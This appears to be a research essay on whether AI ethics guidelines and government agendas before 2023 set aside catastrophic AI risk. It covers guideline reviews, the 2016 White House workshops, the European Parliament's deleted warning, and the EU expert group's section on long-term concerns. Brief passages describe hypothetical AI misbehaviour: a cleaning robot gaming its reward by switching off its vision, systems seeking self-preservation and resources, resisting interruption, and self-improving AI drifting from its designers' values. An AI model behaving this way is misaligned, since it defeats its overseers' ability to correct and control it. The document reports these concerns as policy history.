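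The five reviews chose their documents differently, and not all of them looked for mentions of advanced AI. The earliest, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), used software to search for keywords. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard chose a small set of prominent documents so that readers could compare them side by side.

| Review | Documents | How the reviewers chose them | AGI or existential risk |
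|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 | Itemised lists of general AI principles | One of ten topics; most lists did not cover it |
| Hagendorff | 22 | Guidelines relevant to international debate | No category; the text describes AGI as absent |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Prominent documents about AI in general | Not among the eight main themes |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Web searches and references | No category |
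| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Two online inventories and further searches | 1.5% mainly long-term; 52% both short- and long-term |

The reviews agree closely on present harms. According to a summary by Corrêa and colleagues, Fjeld and colleagues found fairness in all 36 of the documents they reviewed, privacy and accountability in 97%, and transparency in 94%. Hagendorff found privacy and fairness in 18 of 22 guidelines and accountability in 17. Of Fjeld and colleagues' main themes, the closest to catastrophic risk are "safety and security" (81%) and "human control of technology" (69%), and both can refer to an ordinary product such as a self-driving car.

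Zeng and colleagues, who worked mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, recorded which of ten topics each list of principles mentioned, with AGI and superintelligence as one of the topics. They chose a few keywords for each topic and used software to add words of similar meaning. Only one list covered all ten topics. Zeng and colleagues were dissatisfied that so few lists dealt with AGI and recommended long-term planning to prepare for the risks. They also complained that many AI companies did not take safety seriously.

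Keyword searches can mislead when a word has more than one meaning. Zeng and colleagues point out that "race" refers to competition between countries in one document and to ethnicity in another. The word "superintelligence" is less ambiguous, so a search for it is harder to misread.

In the largest review, Corrêa and colleagues sorted the documents into three groups according to the dangers that had motivated them. They classed 47% as short-term, meaning concerned with problems such as discrimination, opacity and privacy, and about 52% as mixed. Only three documents, or 1.5%, were classed as long-term, meaning mainly concerned with dangers such as misaligned AGI, superintelligence and extinction. Judging by the percentages they give, two of the three came from academic institutions and the other from a non-profit.

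The share of guidelines that mentioned catastrophic risk lies somewhere between 1.5% and the total with the mixed group added, which is more than half. The published categories cannot narrow it down further. The mixed group was for documents that combined present problems with longer-term effects, and its examples of such effects include existential risk but also job losses, autonomous weapons, environmental damage and out-of-date schools. A document that discussed privacy and retraining lorry drivers could therefore belong in it without mentioning catastrophic risk.

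Part of the difficulty is that "long-term" is ambiguous. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) explains that some writers use it for issues that arise only with much more advanced AI, and others for anything with lasting consequences, including shifts of power between countries. A guideline can address long-term issues in the second sense without mentioning AGI.

Corrêa and colleagues nevertheless thought that long-term dangers received little attention. They suggested that people in AI might consider these dangers unreal or less urgent than others, or might not know about them. They also estimated that only about 2% of papers at NeurIPS in 2021 dealt with safety, which they defined to include fairness, privacy and interpretability. By that measure, little mainstream technical research addressed either community's concerns.

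Hagendorff reported that AGI "is not discussed in the guidelines". An earlier version, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), stated that none of its 21 guidelines discussed malevolent AGI or existential threats. This is incorrect. Both samples included the Asilomar AI Principles and the OpenAI Charter, which explicitly discuss advanced AI. They also included the White House's 2016 report on the future of AI, which refers to long-term concerns about AGI. Hagendorff counted an issue only if a guideline gave it at least a paragraph, but made an exception for very short documents. The exception should have applied to Asilomar, which has 646 words, and the Charter, which has 441.

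To explain the supposed silence, he suggested that computer scientists had written most of the guidelines and that "real" experts tended to regard strong AI as absurd. In the 2020 version he called the omission justifiable because the technology was "purely speculative", but he criticised the guidelines for leaving out political abuse and environmental harm without good reason. He added, however, that many AI researchers took the danger seriously and that guidelines could consider prohibiting some lines of research. This is one scholar's opinion, but a judgement like this could keep a subject off an agenda without anyone arguing against it.

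### How categories hid the Asilomar principles

Few of the documents discussed advanced AI, and the way reviewers sorted the documents' contents made those few harder to notice. Jobin and colleagues included three documents in their review that the catastrophic-risk community had written or helped to write.

The Future of Life Institute published the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017. Most of the 23 principles cover familiar topics such as privacy, shared benefits and explaining failures. The last five, under the heading "Longer-Term Issues", include calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact and for strict controls on systems that can improve or copy themselves. They also include a warning against assuming any upper limit on future AI capabilities.

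OpenAI's 2018 Charter is about AGI, which its opening lines define as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised, under certain conditions, to stop competing with another project that came close to building AGI first.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2018, is a weaker example. Researchers at FHI, CSER and OpenAI wrote it with others, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. It covers hacking, drones and propaganda, and considers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It shows that the catastrophic-risk community also worked on nearer dangers, sometimes with civil-liberties advocates.

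The review's account of the eleven principles omits most of what was distinctive about these texts. Jobin and colleagues cite Asilomar on privacy, economic prosperity and the misuse of AI for cyberwarfare. They cite the Charter on benefiting humanity, limiting concentrations of power and avoiding conflicts of interest, and the malicious-use report on technology with both civilian and military uses. They do not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction, although some of the 84 documents had raised them.

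The reason is the choice of categories. "Safety" counted towards non-maleficence, along with security and protection from harm. A guideline on keeping delivery robots away from pedestrians and a guideline on keeping a superintelligent system under human control would each add one to the same total of 60. Corrêa and colleagues similarly put "alignment" in a broad category with human-centred design, although safety researchers use the word to mean making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

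This was a reasonable way to find out whether people agreed on general principles, which was the reviewers' question. Any summary of 84 documents has to drop minority views, and a separate category would probably have had a low count. Asilomar, the Charter and the White House report make up three of the documents, or 4%, and even ten would have been only 12%. The coding therefore concealed a concern that probably appeared in only a minority of the documents.

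### How principles passed from one document to the next

Guideline writers read each other's work, and some combined it. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) merged six existing sets of principles: the Asilomar principles, the Montréal Declaration, the general principles of the engineering association IEEE, a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers, the principles in a House of Lords report, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an association founded by technology companies.

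Together these contained 47 principles, which Floridi and colleagues reduced to five. Four came from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They added "explicability", which combined the demands to understand how a system works and to know who is accountable for it. They included Asilomar's warning about future capabilities under non-maleficence, which they subtitled "privacy, security and 'capability caution'".

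In December 2018 the AI HLEG published a draft of its guidelines with the same five principles as *AI4People*. At least four of the paper's 13 authors, including Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, were also members of the AI HLEG, which helps to explain the overlap. The draft's passage on long-term risk led to a dispute inside the group.

A reader who saw only the five headings would not have known that one of the sources had warned about extinction. The warning had its own principle at Asilomar and was one of three items under "non-maleficence" in *AI4People*. An official who read only that heading would have seen nothing to distinguish the warning from data security. This could happen without anyone objecting to the warning. Of the three readings of displacement, this is closest to pre-emption. Other specific demands disappeared in the same way, including Asilomar's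 opposition to an arms race in autonomous weapons.

Copying also limits what can be concluded from the counts. The 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' review include *AI4People*, all six of its sources and the AI HLEG's guidelines. Jobin and colleagues count these eight as separate evidence of a worldwide convergence, although two of them partly repeat the other six. The sample also includes both versions of the IEEE's guidelines and three reports by AI Now. It therefore contains fewer than 84 independent opinions, though people across the world may still have reached the same conclusions independently.

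Effy Vayena helped to write *AI4People* and then to review it. She and Marcello Ienca, a fellow reviewer, later prepared a report for the Council of Europe's committee on AI, *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), which turned a count of what earlier guidelines contained into advice to officials on what to write next. Employees of IBM and the South Korean internet company Naver also helped to write *AI4People*, as did a representative of the trade association Digital Europe.

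### What "responsible AI" had come to mean

By 2019 the phrase "responsible AI" was common, but Jobin and colleagues found that authors who used it rarely explained what responsibility or accountability involved. Some meant acting with integrity, while others meant settling legal liability in advance or protecting employees who report wrongdoing. Authors variously held developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry responsible, and they disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be accountable as a person is. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the software company Sage was among those that placed some responsibility on algorithms.

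In practice, "responsible AI" meant AI that was fair, transparent, safe, respectful of privacy and subject to oversight. This list suited systems that an organisation was already using or about to buy, because a buyer could ask about each item. The consultancies Accenture and PwC both published "responsible AI" frameworks, so by this time the phrase was also a label for a professional service. "Trustworthy AI" had a similar appeal. Companies in particular wanted to build public trust in AI, although a few authors warned that trust might lead people to examine AI less closely.

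Hagendorff noticed that the most popular principles were those for which engineers already had technical solutions, or could imagine them. A company can measure bias with a software toolkit and protect privacy with established methods, but it has no comparable tool for solidarity. Transparency rose from outside the ten most cited principles in 2014 to first place in 2018, and Corrêa and colleagues suspected a similar reason, since researchers had been working on interpretable models for years and had methods to offer. The availability of technical solutions is an alternative to the explanation that the AI ethics and fairness community persuaded everyone of its priorities. Both could be true, since much of that community's early work consisted of making fairness measurable.

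The community's more radical demands rarely appeared in the guidelines. Of the 21 guidelines in the 2019 version of Hagendorff's review, only one, AI Now's 2018 report, discussed the hidden costs of AI, such as the energy it uses and the low-paid workers who label its data. Only two mentioned protection for whistleblowers. If the community had controlled the terms of debate, these subjects would probably have spread along with fairness. Catastrophic risk and some of the concerns of existing AI's critics both fell outside the standard list.

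The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which the Université de Montréal issued in 2017 and revised in 2018, was broader than most other guidelines. It said AI should promote the well-being of "all sentient creatures", which it defined as any being able to feel pleasure, pain or emotions. In his first sample, Hagendorff found no other guideline that dealt with democratic control of AI, or that opposed using AI to impose a particular way of life on people. The declaration also criticised systems that isolate people from those who think differently. Few later documents took up these ideas, although the declaration was one of the six sources for *AI4People*.

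### Were the principles too vague to bind anyone?

Critics complained that anybody could agree to the guidelines. Corrêa and colleagues compared documents that appeared to support the same principle. The Chinese company Tencent's framework calls for audits and for people's right to know about AI systems, whereas a guide by PwC says that people should be able to "look under the hood" but doesn't give them a right to do so. Under the heading of human-centred AI, IBM advised designers to follow the values of "your user group", which they could do while ignoring everyone else. Another document under the same heading said that the public as a whole should determine how developers collect and use its data.

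Almost none of the guidelines had legal force. In the sample of 200, only 4.5% proposed binding rules, and even among government documents only 18.7% did. Hagendorff argued that this weakness partly explained their appeal to companies. An ethics code costs little, improves a company's reputation, and lets the company suggest to legislators that the industry can govern itself. His main example was the Partnership on AI. *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* notes a related complaint that broad principles are not enough to deal with the practical problems AI raises.

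Some experimental evidence suggests that codes of ethics do not change behaviour. In a 2018 study that Hagendorff describes, researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven scenarios involving ethical choices, such as whether to report a problem or how to collect users' data. Some participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and others did not. The two groups' answers did not differ by a statistically significant amount in any scenario. The experiment tested only one code and measured what people said they would do after a single reading, so it could not detect the effects a code might have over years of training and enforcement.

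The philosopher Elizabeth Seger, as summarised by Corrêa and colleagues, defends principles as a starting point that opens discussion about regulation and lets a society bring its own culture into the rules that follow. In the countries covered by Stanford University's AI Index, the number of laws passed that mention AI grew from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. Two thirds of the binding proposals in the sample of 200 came from Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. The guidelines did not necessarily cause the growth in laws, since governments were also reacting to scandals and to the spread of AI.

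The guidelines' vagueness mattered less for setting a policy agenda than for compliance. A developer who reads that AI should be fair learns little about what to build, but an official drafting an AI law could use the principles found in nearly every document (fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability) as a list of topics to cover.

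## Was catastrophic risk on government agendas before 2023?

Government bodies in the United States and Europe discussed advanced AI several times before 2023, but they seldom made anyone responsible for acting on it. The claim that attention to present harms displaced catastrophic risk can be true only if catastrophic risk was already on the agenda. In each document, officials may have considered that risk and set it aside, mentioned it without acting, or never raised it.

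### The White House workshops of 2016

The fullest discussion took place in Washington in the last year of Barack Obama's presidency. On 3 May 2016, Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, announced a White House initiative on AI in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He named jobs, safety and regulation as difficult areas and warned that AI systems could "behave in surprising ways".

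The White House planned four public workshops with universities and non-profits. Bender (2016), in *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group*, listed their subjects as law and governance (Seattle), AI for social good (Washington), safety and control (Pittsburgh), and near-term social and economic effects (New York). A fifth, on emerging topics, was added in Palo Alto. More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person, according to the initiative's October report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

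MIRI attended the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author spoke there, was a new paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere about the accidents a cleaning robot might cause. For instance, a robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess might switch off its own vision. None of the paper's examples is a catastrophe, but MIRI recommended it to the government because the same design faults could do far more damage in a more capable system. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the best protection available was extensive testing, in which developers list the bad outcomes they can think of and check for each one.

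The New York workshop on 7 July was the first AI Now symposium, chaired by Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts spent the day in a closed session on inequality, labour, ethics and health care before a public event in the evening. "These are the structural issues of the present," Crawford told the audience, according to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016).

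Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard privacy researcher, described a Google advertising system that offered to look up arrest records when someone searched for a Black-sounding name. GeekWire reported that she wanted elected politicians, not the technology, to control the norms AI followed. Another speaker, Obama's chief economist Jason Furman, said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]".

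Two leading figures in the AI ethics and fairness community ran one of the initiative's five workshops. But the White House had planned separate events for near-term effects and for safety, so neither subject displaced the other on the programme.

### What the public told the White House

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) invited written comments on safety and control, as well as law, public benefit, and social and economic effects. It received 161 responses between 27 June and the 22 July deadline. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces extracts from those that dealt with safety or the long-term future of AI.

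In MIRI's submission, Nate Soares explained that an advanced system could be dangerous without being conscious or rebellious, because it might pursue its programmed goal "all too well" when that goal differed from what its designers intended. He compared the problem to designing a tax code that reliably has good effects, which is hard even though taxpayers have some common sense and goodwill. An AI system might have neither, and would act much faster. He also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that any sufficiently capable system would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both would help it complete its task.

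MIRI asked for three kinds of technical research:

- **Value specification:** defining goals that capture what a system's operators want.
- **High reliability:** making sure that a system pursues those goals consistently, and that others can verify this.
- **Error tolerance:** limiting the damage from design mistakes, for example by building a system that has no incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown.

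MIRI also wanted policymakers to encourage AI developers to cooperate, since developers who feared losing a race would cut corners on safety. But it recommended "against broad regulatory interventions", because experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and the technology could do a lot of good in the meantime.

People from the other three main catastrophic-risk organisations also wrote in. Nick Bostrom of FHI proposed four "shovel ready" research topics, including how to stop an AI system from resisting human attempts to interrupt it. Anthony Aguirre of FLI asked for more funding for safety research. Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, cited an earlier prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would have an enormous effect on the economy, though nobody could be sure whether the effect would be good or bad. Manuel Beltran of Boeing also raised concerns, writing that AGI had "dubious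 benefits and ominous consequences".

Other respondents urged the government to give such fears little weight. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery thought it was decades away and might never arrive. The US Chamber of Commerce said fears of "rogue AI" came from misunderstanding the technology. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in science fiction and school debating clubs.

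These sceptics represented computer scientists, business and a think tank that wanted the government to leave AI developers room to innovate. None spoke for the AI ethics and fairness community. However, MIRI chose the extracts, so they can't show what most of the 161 respondents cared about, or whether a fairness advocate made a similar argument elsewhere.

Several respondents treated the two sets of concerns as compatible. In its submission, Google praised both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and work on bias by Moritz Hardt, the co-founder of the fairness workshop, who was then at Google. AAAI was sceptical about superintelligence but called for urgent research on AI safety and for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering".

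### "Little impact on current policy"

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, published its report on 12 October 2016. The report described a catastrophic scenario in which a sufficiently intelligent system could design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines were far more intelligent than people. If such machines controlled critical systems, humans might be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

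The Council's technology committee then judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", though it accepted that prudence required "some attention" to the possibility.

The committee thought AGI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, Obama's science adviser John Holdren and chief technology officer Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. But the report also cited a survey, co-written by Bostrom, in which half of the AI researchers who replied saw at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, 24 years away. The Council considered these predictions highly uncertain and pointed to a long history of over-optimistic AI forecasts.

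The committee also argued that the government's near-term policies should be "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. The government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI was already causing, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This would build the capacity to handle more extreme risks later.

This was a reasonable position in 2016, given what the catastrophic-risk community was asking for. MIRI, like most of the other respondents, wanted research and opposed broad regulation, so the government had to reject few of the community's proposals. The argument is weaker for precautions that make sense only if the danger is real, such as the strict controls on self-improving systems that the Asilomar principles proposed a few months later. Experience with privacy rules also does little to prepare a government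 for losing control of an AI system.

The report's recommendations show more clearly what officials expected to happen next. Those closest to the two communities' concerns were:

| Subject | Recommendation | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI | Track milestones and report regularly to senior officials | The government's AI subcommittee |
| Progress in AI | Monitor AI in other countries | Federal government |
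| Progress in AI | Keep the government informed, including about milestones likely to come soon | Industry |
| Research | Give priority to basic and long-term AI research | Federal government |
| Fairness | Take extra care that systems used in important decisions about individuals are effective and fair | Federal agencies |
| Fairness | Review grant terms so that AI bought with federal money is transparent and supported by evidence of fairness | Agencies that fund state and local governments |
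| Ethics | Teach ethics, security, privacy and safety in AI courses | Schools and universities |
| Safety | Develop a mature field of AI safety engineering | AI and safety professionals and their societies |

The recommendations on milestones were a modest response to concerns about AGI. Researchers had suggested several signs that AGI might be approaching, including a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning tasks as well as a person, and a system that could use what it learned by translating English into Spanish to write poetry in Russian. Officials would have had some warning if they had kept watching for such signs.

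In the report's recommendation on "long-term" research, the phrase refers to basic research that takes too long to pay off for companies to fund it. This research was meant to advance AI and promote economic growth, so it might have brought AGI closer without making it any safer.

The Council gave federal agencies specific fairness checks to make when they bought or used AI, but it assigned safety engineering work to professional societies and none to the government.

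The report clearly shows the influence of fairness researchers. The Council cited ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, published less than five months earlier, and noted that workshop speakers had often mentioned it. It also borrowed Hardt's example of software that detects false names. Such software might learn that unusual first names are often fake, and then wrongly reject the real names of people from a small ethnic minority. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if the data represented the population accurately.

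But officials had also learned about fairness outside the workshops. They described it as the same concern the White House had raised in its 2014 review of big data. They also saw fairness and safety as related technical problems, since developers in both fields try to prevent unintended behaviour and produce evidence that a system will work as it should.

MIRI welcomed the report, calling it "very promising" and the recommendations on AGI "reasonable", and hoped that they would lead to a deeper discussion among researchers. It also quoted an interview in which Obama saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" for general intelligence, although he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. MIRI's response is some evidence that the catastrophic-risk community did not feel pushed aside in 2016, although a small organisation hoping for more access to government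 had reason to be polite.

### What happened to research on long-term safety

The government published a research plan with the report, and it contained a stronger statement on advanced AI. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, from the programme that coordinates federal computing research, included a passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". AI systems might one day be able to rewrite much of their own software, so the plan called for research on how to:

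- check whether a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals;
- confine a system while people evaluate it;
- infer what users value and intend;
- give a system values that it provably cannot remove by modifying itself.

The catastrophic-risk community had worked on these problems for years. The plan quoted from the research priorities in FLI's 2015 open letter and cited a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from AGI.

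The passage is one paragraph long and does not assign the research to any agency or set a budget. The plan's paragraph on fairness and transparency is about as long and equally general, though two further passages cover how to build AI that follows ethical and legal norms. The federal plan therefore included both communities' concerns as research topics.

The main follow-up was on jobs. In December 2016 the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, a study of automation that the October report had recommended. Staff from the president's economic and budget offices worked on it. The administration left office a month later, about three months after promising to track milestones towards AGI.

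Officials updated the research plan in 2019 and 2023, and before the second update they received advice that touched on advanced AI. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, began its recommendations by urging caution about research that could lead to "general purpose" or "human-like" AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2022), which studies threats to civilisation, asked for changes to seven of the plan's eight aims. It introduced its staff as researchers on AI ethics and governance, and asked for a "more robust and inclusive approach" to both. This wording fits the pre-emption reading, because it suggests that "ethics" had become the normal way to raise such concerns with officials, but it may equally reflect what the institute's researchers believed.

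NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) kept the eight existing strategies and added a ninth on international collaboration. It changed the first strategy from "long-term investments in AI research" to long-term investments in "responsible AI research".

### A warning the European Parliament removed

In Europe, an early draft of a parliamentary resolution on robots contained a much more direct warning. Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament (MEP) from Luxembourg, drafted the resolution for the legal affairs committee. In *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2016) wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, this could threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival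 of the species". The warning was a recital, one of the opening clauses that give the reasons for a resolution's demands.

That October, committee members proposed changes to the recital. Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja Kallas related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists an amendment to delete it, with no reason given. Kallas, a liberal MEP from Estonia, later became the country's prime minister. Parltrack also lists another member's milder amendment, which stated that AI could pose a challenge "at some future point" if not "closely monitored".

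By January 2017 the committee had cut the recital to a single neutral sentence, stating only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term" (Delvaux, 2017, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*). Parliament adopted that sentence unchanged on 16 February 2017.

This is a clear case of removal, almost two years before the AI HLEG published its draft guidelines, which included a passage on long-term risk. Successive versions of the resolution also show the committee's other changes.

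Some of the changes gave more weight to present harms. The committee added a recital on discrimination, due process and transparency in machine learning, and a demand that people always be able to learn the reasons for any AI-assisted decision that substantially affects their lives. It also added justice to the resolution's list of ethical principles.

But the committee also removed optimistic speculation. It cut the draft's promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term, which Delvaux had included along with a mention that robots might become self-aware. That mention was cut too. The committee seems to have wanted a more sober document overall, not just one that left out catastrophic risk.

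The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) also strengthened the draft's text on advanced AI in two places. The draft had asked for research that could be checked in the short term into the "real risks and opportunities" of robotics, while the final text called for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities". A new paragraph called it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". An MEP worried about loss of control could have preferred these paragraphs to a recital, because they contained demands.

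No available record links the deletion to the AI ethics and fairness community. Another of Kallas's amendments suggests a different motive, a fear of regulating too early. Delvaux had written that European industry could benefit from a coherent approach to regulation, and Kallas wanted to add "once technologies emerge and mature". This doesn't prove why Kallas opposed the warning about survival, and other members may have had other reasons.

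The resolution had little effect on policy towards advanced AI. Parliament could only ask the European Commission to propose legislation, and its main request was for rules on who pays when a robot causes damage. In a reply reported by The Parliament Magazine, the speaker agreed that research should continue but, on liability, pointed to existing European law on machinery, product safety and medical devices.

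### Britain and the US security commission

British parliamentary committees mostly dealt with existing AI. In October 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published a report on robotics and AI, with an ethics chapter that covered testing, transparency, bias, privacy and accountability. The committee proposed a standing commission to study AI's social, ethical and legal effects. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed five principles for AI, most of them about the common good, fairness, privacy and education. The fifth was that AI should never have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people, which could apply to weapons or fraud as much as to superintelligent systems.

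In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the British government said it took seriously the long-term risk of AGI that does not share human goals. It also promised to work with national security officials and leading researchers on how the public sector could reduce catastrophic risks. This was a firmer commitment than the White House had made in 2016, although no law or dedicated public body followed before 2023. Bias, privacy and transparency had dominated AI ethics for the previous five years, but this attention to present harms did not prevent the government from raising catastrophic risk.

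The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, delivered its final report to Congress and the president in March 2021. The report was mainly about competition with China and the military use of AI. Its most prominent recommendation on catastrophic risk was that only humans should be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. National security concerns left less room in the report for the risk of losing control of AI than fairness concerns did.

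### Considered, mentioned or absent?

The White House considered catastrophic risk and set most of it aside. It held a workshop on safety and control, asked the public about them, described the possibility of extinction and explained why that possibility should have little influence on policy. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, this was a decision rather than a nondecision. Officials left some work in place, including the milestones and research topics, but no one had a strong duty to continue it after the administration changed.

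The European Parliament's resolution mentioned catastrophic risk, but no action followed. The same was true of the British strategy until 2023, although the strategy did promise some work. Catastrophic risk hardly appeared in the main proposals of Britain's parliamentary committees. The US security commission dealt with one kind of catastrophe, nuclear war, but gave far less attention to losing control of AI.

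The claim that attention to present harms displaced catastrophic risk assumes that catastrophic risk was already on government agendas, which is partly true. Governments treated it as a research topic or a remote possibility, but it had no major programme or law that could have been replaced. Ethics advocates were present in Washington, but the recorded objections to worrying about superintelligence came from computer scientists, business and a think tank. In the European Parliament, someone removed a warning about human survival, but no evidence connects ethics advocates to that decision.

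## Who removed long-term risk from the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines?

In 2017, members of the European Parliament cut a warning about human survival, and nobody recorded why. Two years later, the AI HLEG took most of a similar warning out of its ethics guidelines. Several of the people involved described the argument, making this the best-documented case of removal before 2023. The case is awkward for the AI ethics and fairness community because journalists reported that two ethicists had threatened to leave the AI HLEG if the warning stayed.

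### A group that had to agree

The European Commission set up the AI HLEG in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and then to recommend policies and investments to European governments. The 52 members had six months to draft the guidelines and three more to revise them.

Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that members met nine times in person. Their rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. Any member could also refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, though nobody did. Smuha argues that these rules prevented any one interest group from imposing its views on the others. But a consensus rule also helps a determined minority, because a few members who reject a passage can hold up the whole document.

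Critics complained that business had too many seats, but they disagreed on how many it had. The journalists Klöver and Fanta published their own count in *No red lines*, an account of the negotiations for which they interviewed members. AlgorithmWatch and a group of Swiss researchers gave another in their comments on the draft, *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, whose main author was the ethicist Michele Loi. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who represented the European University Association in the group, gave a third in slides for the European Parliament in March 2019.

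| Who counted | Business | Academia | Civil society | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klöver and Fanta | 23, or 26 with trade associations | No total given | 10 | No total given |
| Loi | 24 | 17 | 5 | 6 |
| Metzinger | 23 | 19 | 10 | None |

The counts differ mostly in how they classify members. Loi has a separate category for bodies such as the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. Metzinger's three categories already add up to 52, and he counts as many companies as Klöver and Fanta do, so he probably included the trade associations in civil society. By these counts, business held 44% to 50% of the seats and civil society 10% to 19%. Metzinger says only four members were philosophers.

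Counting seats can also miss connections between members. The software company SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to a trade association with a seat, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that industry was too dominant.

### The warning in the December draft

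The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) came out on 18 December. Its first chapter ended with a list of "critical concerns". Four of them dealt with technology that companies, governments or armies were already using or developing: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, the scoring of citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth, section 5.5, was about "potential longer-term concerns" and gave three examples:

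- **Artificial consciousness:** an AI system that has subjective experiences. Such systems might suffer in large numbers, and people might have to treat them as having rights.
- **Artificial moral agents:** systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them. This could make it hard to keep humans responsible for what happens, and could threaten human self-determination.
- **Self-improving AGI:** a general system that develops a more powerful successor without supervision, which may then develop another. Even if the original designers had carefully given it human values, nothing would guarantee that later generations kept them.

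The last of these was a central worry of the catastrophic-risk community, and the same technical problem had appeared in the US government's 2016 research plan.

The AI HLEG accepted that these concerns were speculative and wrote that the technologies seemed "to belong to the very distant future". It argued that even a very improbable event can deserve attention if the harm would be great enough. The group also mentioned "black swans", events so rare that nobody may have observed one, which makes their probability impossible to calculate. It therefore recommended keeping long-term risks in view and spending money to reduce the uncertainty about them. In a footnote, it added that research on self-improving AGI should meet safety conditions. The section did not propose banning or slowing any research.

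In a notice above section 5.5, the members wrote that the section had proved "highly controversial" among them, that they had not agreed how far these areas raised concerns, and that they wanted the public's views. A similar notice covered the whole list, so members also disagreed about the other four concerns.

Klöver and Fanta attribute the warning to Metzinger and other members. Metzinger had made much the same case before joining the group. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015), which he wrote with five others, argued that people should take very grave risks seriously even when their probability is low. It had sections on superintelligence and artificial consciousness. Its publisher was the Effective Altruism Foundation, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. So Metzinger was an advocate inside the group for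 ideas from the catastrophic-risk community, although he was there to represent universities.

### What outsiders asked for

The public could comment until 1 February 2019, and more than 500 people and organisations did. Smuha describes AGI and artificial moral agents as the most obvious subject on which the comments contradicted each other. The comments were therefore split in the same way as the group, and the consultation did not resolve the disagreement.

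Organisations that agreed on little else opposed section 5.5 in two submissions. AlgorithmWatch and its Swiss co-authors, who belonged to the AI ethics and fairness community, complained that the draft gave no scientific basis for judging long-term harm. Loi and the other signatories thought that including "merely hypothetical ideas of long-term harm" could weaken the document's respectability and practical relevance. This was a small part of a long submission, and they wrote much more about whether online consent is meaningful and about the mathematical conflict between definitions of fairness, which the draft had overlooked.

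Their objection was partly about a lack of evidence, which the AI HLEG could have addressed by citing research. The draft's footnotes explained why self-improving AGI might be dangerous but cited none. The point about respectability is harder to answer. If readers associate AGI with science fiction, even a careful paragraph about it can make them trust the rest of the document less. That gave people who wanted action on present harms a practical reason to leave AGI out, whatever they thought of the risk.

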